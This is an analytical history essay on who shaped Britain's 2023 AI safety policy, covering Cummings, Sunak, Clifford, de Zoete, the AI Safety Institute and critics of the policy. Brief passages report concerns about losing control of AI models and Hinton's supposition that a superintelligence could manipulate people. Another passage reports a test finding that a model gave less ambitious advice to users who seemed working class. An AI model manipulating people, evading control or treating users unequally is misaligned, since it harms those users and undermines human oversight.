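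Cummings was harsher in January 2024, eleven weeks after Bletchley. He wrote that in 2019–20 he had started crucial work on everything in his list of terms, including AI, and that most of it had since "stopped, slowed, or reversed". He did not name AISI as an exception. Perhaps he thought it was irrelevant, because he had asked for national capabilities in AI and AISI's main job was to test models built by others.

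Cummings never claims in the post, the interview or the statement to have created the Taskforce, AISI or the summit, so people who credit him with creating the Taskforce go further than he does there. His silence isn't a denial, because he writes a great deal, much of it for paying subscribers, and praising the Taskforce would have meant giving Sunak some credit. But he readily discusses his record. Elsewhere on the same *Q&A* page he lists sixteen areas of work that occupied him in No. 10 besides Covid, and mentions AI there only in connection with the data team, drones and European regulation. He also names two of his recruits from 2020, the AI researcher Logan Graham and the neuroscientist James Phillips, without linking either of them to the Taskforce.

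### October 2026

Cummings (2026) returned to the subject in *AI and power* on 30 October 2026, after another visit to the San Francisco Bay Area. By then OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science. Cummings predicted more destruction than the optimists expect and wrote that attempts by "the old regimes" to regulate AI would probably do more harm than good in general. He hoped AI would hasten the end of those regimes, because he thinks they are driving their countries towards violence and war. He presented these views as working notes and called them "highly incoherent".

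Cummings had already expressed doubts about regulation in March 2023. He accepted that it was coming, and sympathised both with people who thought it necessary and with those who expected a "car crash". He thought that if governments treated AI like an ordinary safety problem, they would stop a lot of useful work and might even encourage dangerous work. He pointed to the American health agencies that had held up rapid Covid testing, and to the EU's data protection rules.

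These doubts are also consistent with his advice to Sunak. A government can hire experts and buy chips without writing rules for companies, and AISI has no power to block a model's release.

His view of who should act has changed more. In March 2023 he still thought Sunak could do something useful, although he warned that anyone with a good plan would need a second plan for getting a dysfunctional government to adopt it. By January 2024 he wanted an early election so that Starmer could fail as fast as possible, and by 2026 he hoped the whole system would end. This is hard to reconcile with his sense of urgency about AI. If AI is as dangerous as he believes and is advancing this quickly, the governments he has given up on will make many of the most important decisions before anyone can replace them. In 2023 one of those governments, Sunak's, set up a working team of AI researchers within months,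 roughly as he had recommended.

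## Other accounts of who drove the 2023 policy

The simplest alternative to explanations involving Cummings is that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, drove the policy himself. Other accounts credit Sunak's advisers, or ChatGPT and the companies building such systems. Critics of the policy blame investors and donors with an interest in distant risks.

### Rishi Sunak

Only Sunak could call a summit of world leaders, and observers treated it as his own project. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, in *Business appointment application* (2025), called him "the driving force" behind the Bletchley summit. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, thought Sunak could claim some real successes, though voters were unlikely to notice them.

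Sunak's tone on AI changed in May 2023. In March his government had promised a "pro-innovation" approach, which meant light regulation. On 18 May he promised "guardrails", as LBC reported in *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023), but the threats under discussion were still mainly lost jobs and disinformation.

Six days later Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic came to Downing Street. Two people with knowledge of the meeting described it for Time's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). After a polite conversation about the British economy, Sunak surprised them by saying he wanted to talk about the risks of AI. He invited them to the summit and got each of them to promise the government access to new models before release. On 12 June he announced the access deal at a technology conference in London,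 where he said leading on AI "also means leading on AI safety".

According to Milligan and Deutsch's *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (2023), Sunak was pressing other countries by October to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration accepted very similar wording two weeks later.

Sunak's policy on regulation changed much less than his tone. On 31 May, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) described the government as "keenly light touch". The Institute for Government noted that in his speech before the summit, Sunak still said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

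The appointments committee called Sunak the driving force while judging his application to work for Anthropic, so its phrase carries less weight than a historian's would. Sunak became a paid, part-time senior adviser to the company in 2025 and said he would give the money to a charity he and his wife had founded. The committee found no suggestion that he had made any decision in office with the post in mind. Anthropic approached him after he stopped leading the Conservatives, and his only recorded meeting with the company as prime minister, apart from large events, was the one on 24 May. Sunak now works for a company that has an interest in how people remember the 2023 decisions, but his appointment doesn't cast doubt on who took them.

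That Sunak took the decisions also leaves open who persuaded him.

### The advisers

Matt Clifford has a strong claim to have driven the policy, because he was involved at almost every stage. In the summer of 2022 the investor Reid Hoffman, then on OpenAI's board, showed him an unreleased version of ChatGPT. Clifford asked whether any government had seen it. None had, so he used his contacts at ARIA, which he had just begun to chair, to arrange a meeting between Altman and Sunak, who was not yet prime minister. Clarke (2025) reports this in *Matt Clifford*, a profile for the Observer. Several people told her that Sunak was impressed by the demonstration but did not immediately grasp what it meant, and that the excitement over ChatGPT later caught him off guard.

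Clifford helped design the Taskforce in spring 2023, according to Time's *Matt Clifford* (2024), and led the negotiations at Bletchley that autumn. He was also one of the first people around Sunak to talk publicly about losing control of AI. In an interview reported in The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), he said that we don't currently know how to control these models. The IET, an engineering institution, reported that he then had to disown headlines claiming he had predicted that AI could kill many people within two years.

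Clifford had commercial interests throughout. His investment company, Entrepreneur First, counts Hassabis and Hoffman among its backers, according to his website. When an MP asked why he was not going to work for the new AI Safety Institute, he replied that he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders". In September 2026 he joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* attacked the move as a gift to American technology companies. According to a letter to Parliament by the science minister, McDonald (2026), officials learned of his plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards so that he could stay at ARIA. The letter says that his appointment became public on 2 September, and that four days later he decided to resign as ARIA's chair but was to stay until 6 November to allow a handover.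 The prime minister who made the 2023 policy and the adviser who helped design it have both since gone to work for Anthropic, one of the three companies at the May meeting.

Henry de Zoete gets less attention than Clifford but may have mattered as much. Dunn (2026) writes in *The silent coup*, a New Statesman investigation, that de Zoete arrived in Downing Street in 2022 and went to see Simon Case, the cabinet secretary. He told Case that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing. De Zoete then arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman met Sunak and played him a convincing AI imitation of a real person's voice.

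Before Ian Hogarth was appointed to chair the Taskforce, his influence came from his writing. In 2018 he asked whether Britain should have blocked Google's purchase of DeepMind, in a passage that the AI Now Institute quotes. In April 2023 he argued in a Financial Times essay that a few companies were racing to build what he called "God-like AI", which they could not control, with almost no democratic oversight. Ministers had already announced the Taskforce by then, but had not chosen a chair. The essay very likely helped make him a candidate, and the government chose someone who had publicly committed himself to treating the extreme risks as real.

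Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, added support from outside government in their report *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), published on 13 June. They wanted the Taskforce to report directly to the prime minister, with more money and protection from the Treasury's usual procedures. Because the Taskforce had no target as clear as buying vaccines, they proposed an exploratory phase before it settled on a mission.

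Blair and Hague's most ambitious idea was Sentinel, a national laboratory that would develop tests for the most capable models and methods for controlling them. Companies would hand over the details of their systems, voluntarily at first and perhaps later by law. Sentinel is much closer to AISI than anything Cummings had proposed in public. But Blair and Hague wanted it to become the "brain" of an international regulator, and they suggested it would need resources comparable to those of DeepMind, which had spent about £1 billion a year.

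Blair and Hague's report came too late to have caused the main decisions. Ministers had included a reporting line to the prime minister in March, funded the unit in April and announced the summit a few days before the report came out. The report could have encouraged them to give AISI a permanent research role. There is a claim that James Phillips, the neuroscientist Cummings had recruited, co-wrote it, but he is not among its seven named contributors.

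### ChatGPT and the companies

Another explanation gives the individuals a smaller role. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and any government would have had to respond. A former No. 10 official told Dunn that a "tense" competition for money, staff and power followed in Whitehall, where at least seven offices and bodies wanted a say and none had clear authority over AI. A prime minister's decision to set up a new unit would settle much of that competition.

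Clifford gave MPs a more technical version of this argument a week after Bletchley, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of $60 million. The next generation of models, due in 2024, would receive 10 to 100 times as much investment. More investment reliably produced more capable systems, but even their makers couldn't predict what those systems would be able to do. The government therefore had about a year to learn how to test them, which is why it held the summit so quickly.

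Well-known scientists also raised the alarm. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, warned the Cabinet Office minister Alex Burghart about superintelligence. Someone who was there told Dunn that Hinton said Donald Trump had caused the 2021 attack on the US Capitol "just from tweeting". Hinton then asked what a superintelligence could get people to do, according to the same person. In May 2023 Hinton left Google and began to speak publicly. At the end of that month, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A contributor to the law blog Inforrm (2023) wrote on 7 June that such claims seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action.

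This explains why governments acted in 2023 but not why Britain acted as it did. Ministers in Paris and Berlin also saw ChatGPT, but Britain was the first country to get the leading companies to agree to early access. Dunn suggests this was partly because Britain had sold DeepMind and had no frontier model of its own, so the best role left to it was to bring others together. Many other countries were in that position or a worse one, but Britain also had DeepMind's headquarters in London and a prime minister who was interested.

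The promises also show how much the government depended on the companies. In the weeks after Sunak's speech, Time reports, officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model itself. The companies refused. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their tests through an ordinary chat interface, and admitted privately that asking had been a mistake. They settled for the companies' promise to keep no logs of the tests. Clifford told MPs in November that the government had "not asked at this stage for full model weights". His statement is hard to reconcile with Time's account, unless he was talking only about the agreements then under negotiation.

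### The critics' account

Critics agree that outsiders influenced Sunak but think the influence was harmful. Spiked (2023) wrote, "The weirdos have captured Westminster." Critics argue that companies and donors turned the government's attention to speculative disasters and away from harm AI was already doing, such as discrimination and the misuse of personal data. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that fear of extinction "eclipsed" these problems in many policy fights.

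The most detailed version, which concerns money, appears in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a dossier by the journalism non-profit The Citizens, and in the group's Byline Times article, *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). Entrepreneur First had raised £130 million the year before from investors including DeepMind's co-founders Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The Citizens also traced links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose biggest donors have heavily funded AI safety. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who was helping to plan the Taskforce's work, had received about $2.3 million from bodies linked to the movement. Paul Christiano, who sat on the advisory board, had advised Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI. At the time he worked at OpenAI and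 shared a house with Open Philanthropy's executive director. Part of Christiano's research centre was one of the Taskforce's first partners.

These connections deserved scrutiny, and the department did not reply when The Citizens asked how its rules on conflicts of interest would work in practice. But Krueger and Christiano joined after ministers had made safety the unit's main job. Although they could have influenced which risks it studied, The Citizens' evidence about them does not explain the turn toward safety that spring. The evidence about Clifford is more relevant because he was advising Sunak by then.

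The critics also say that big companies wanted to frighten governments into rules that would keep competitors out. Sunak imposed no such rules, and the industry was divided on the subject. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister who was then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that the focus on safety was "putting people off AI". Meta was giving away its models for others to build on, so it had a commercial reason to object.

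The people accused mostly reply that present and future harms are a false choice. Hassabis thought both mattered and said it would be foolish to wait "till the eve of AGI" before discussing its risks, ITPro Today reported. Clifford told MPs that he rejected the distinction because models a year away were hardly a long-term problem. Emran Mian, the civil servant who gave evidence with him, called the split "massively oversold". They said the Taskforce's researchers had shown at Bletchley that a model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed working class. Clifford did accept that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, which was a large part of the critics' complaint. Open Philanthropy answered a similar charge in an American dispute two years later, telling Fortune (2025) that leaders in both parties shared its concerns and that it also valued AI's benefits.

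### Who had worked with Cummings

Cummings could have influenced Sunak without speaking to him, because a few of the people he had hired or worked with were close enough to the 2023 policy to bring his concerns into it.

De Zoete was the closest to Cummings. He worked with him at the Department for Education and on Vote Leave, and joined the Cabinet Office's board as a non-executive member in 2020, Cummings's last year in government. According to the Oxford Martin School's biography, *Henry de Zoete*, he led Britain's approach to AI as the prime minister's adviser, including the summit and the creation of AISI. His ties to Cummings and his role in the policy are documented, but there is no comparable evidence that he got his views on AI from Cummings. He had also worked with Altman in Silicon Valley, and in Dunn's account he went to Case because of what the companies had told the White House.

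Phillips is the clearest case of someone Cummings brought into government. He told Dunn that he had expected to find "deep competence" behind the political circus, but found the few experts outnumbered. In 2021, two years before the Taskforce, he warned a group of MPs that whoever built an AI model could give it their own politics, and one of them asked him, "What's AI?" But he was not among the people named when the government announced the Taskforce's leadership, and his warnings alone don't show that he helped decide the 2023 policy.

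A former member of Cummings's No. 10 team, writing as one of his "weirdos and misfits", gave another account in The Spectator just before the Bletchley summit. The writer said the team often talked to AI researchers who believed they were much closer to superintelligence than the public knew, and that some were frightened of what they were building. This is better support than the T-shirt for Cummings's claim that he brought in people who would take advanced AI seriously. Like his own account, though, it dates from 2023, when many people wanted to have seen the problem early.

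The link through 10DS is institutional. The Taskforce's first report records that the team helped it with computing power. This help did not give 10DS a say in the policy. Laura Gilbert, who ran the team, had been hired through an advertised post.

Marc Warner's connection is mostly personal. His brother Ben worked for Cummings in No. 10, Cummings recommended Marc's Twitter account, and the government quoted Marc welcoming the Taskforce's funding. This doesn't show that he or his company, Faculty, helped design the Taskforce. Any testing Faculty later did for the unit would make it a supplier.

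The case for Clifford as a Cummings ally is weaker still. Byline Times links the two men through ARIA, which was Cummings's idea. But ministers chose Clifford to chair it in 2022, as ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?* records, more than a year after Cummings had left. ARIA may still have had an unintended effect, since Clifford used his contacts there to introduce Sunak to Altman. Byline Times also notes that Cummings brought Hassabis into the government's scientific discussions of Covid in 2020. But by 2023 Hassabis ran one of the world's leading AI companies from London, so Sunak hardly needed Cummings's help to find him.

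### Which came first

| When | Warnings and outside events | Government decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer to autumn 2022 | Clifford sees ChatGPT early and introduces Altman to Sunak | |
| Late 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT (30 November) | Sunak announces a scheme to recruit young AI researchers (November) |
| Early 2023 | Altman plays Sunak a deepfake | |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 (14th); Cummings publishes his post (week of the 22nd) | Ministers announce the Taskforce (13th) and light regulation (29th) |
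| April 2023 | Hogarth publishes his essay | Ministers fund the Taskforce and add safety to its aims (24th) |
| May 2023 | Hinton speaks out after leaving Google; the extinction statement appears (30th) | Sunak promises "guardrails" (18th) and meets the three company heads (24th) |
| June 2023 | Blair and Hague publish their report (13th) | Sunak announces the summit (7th) and the access deal (12th), then appoints Hogarth (18th) |

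De Zoete's warning to Case also dates from 2022, so the private warnings came first by several months. Sunak had met Altman before becoming prime minister, but his government still announced a Taskforce in March 2023 without mentioning safety. Private briefings evidently were not enough on their own to change the policy, which fits Clarke's report that Sunak was slow to see what the technology meant.

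The order of events in May is less certain. Time's witnesses remembered Sunak asking the company heads on 24 May why they had signed the extinction statement, which was not published until six days later. He may have seen it in advance, or the witnesses may have combined two memories. The discussion that day did cover existential threats. If Time is also right that Sunak invited the company heads to the summit then, he had decided to hold it before the statement was published, and the statement can at most have strengthened his case for it.

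Safety entered the Taskforce's aims between 13 March and 24 April, so those six weeks are the important period for judging Cummings's influence. His post appeared in those weeks, but so did GPT-4 and Hogarth's essay, and Clifford was helping to design the unit that spring. Any of the people involved could have read the post, and several knew Cummings or his writing. Crediting the post with the change would require evidence that one of them acted on it and would not have done the same after hearing from the companies directly.
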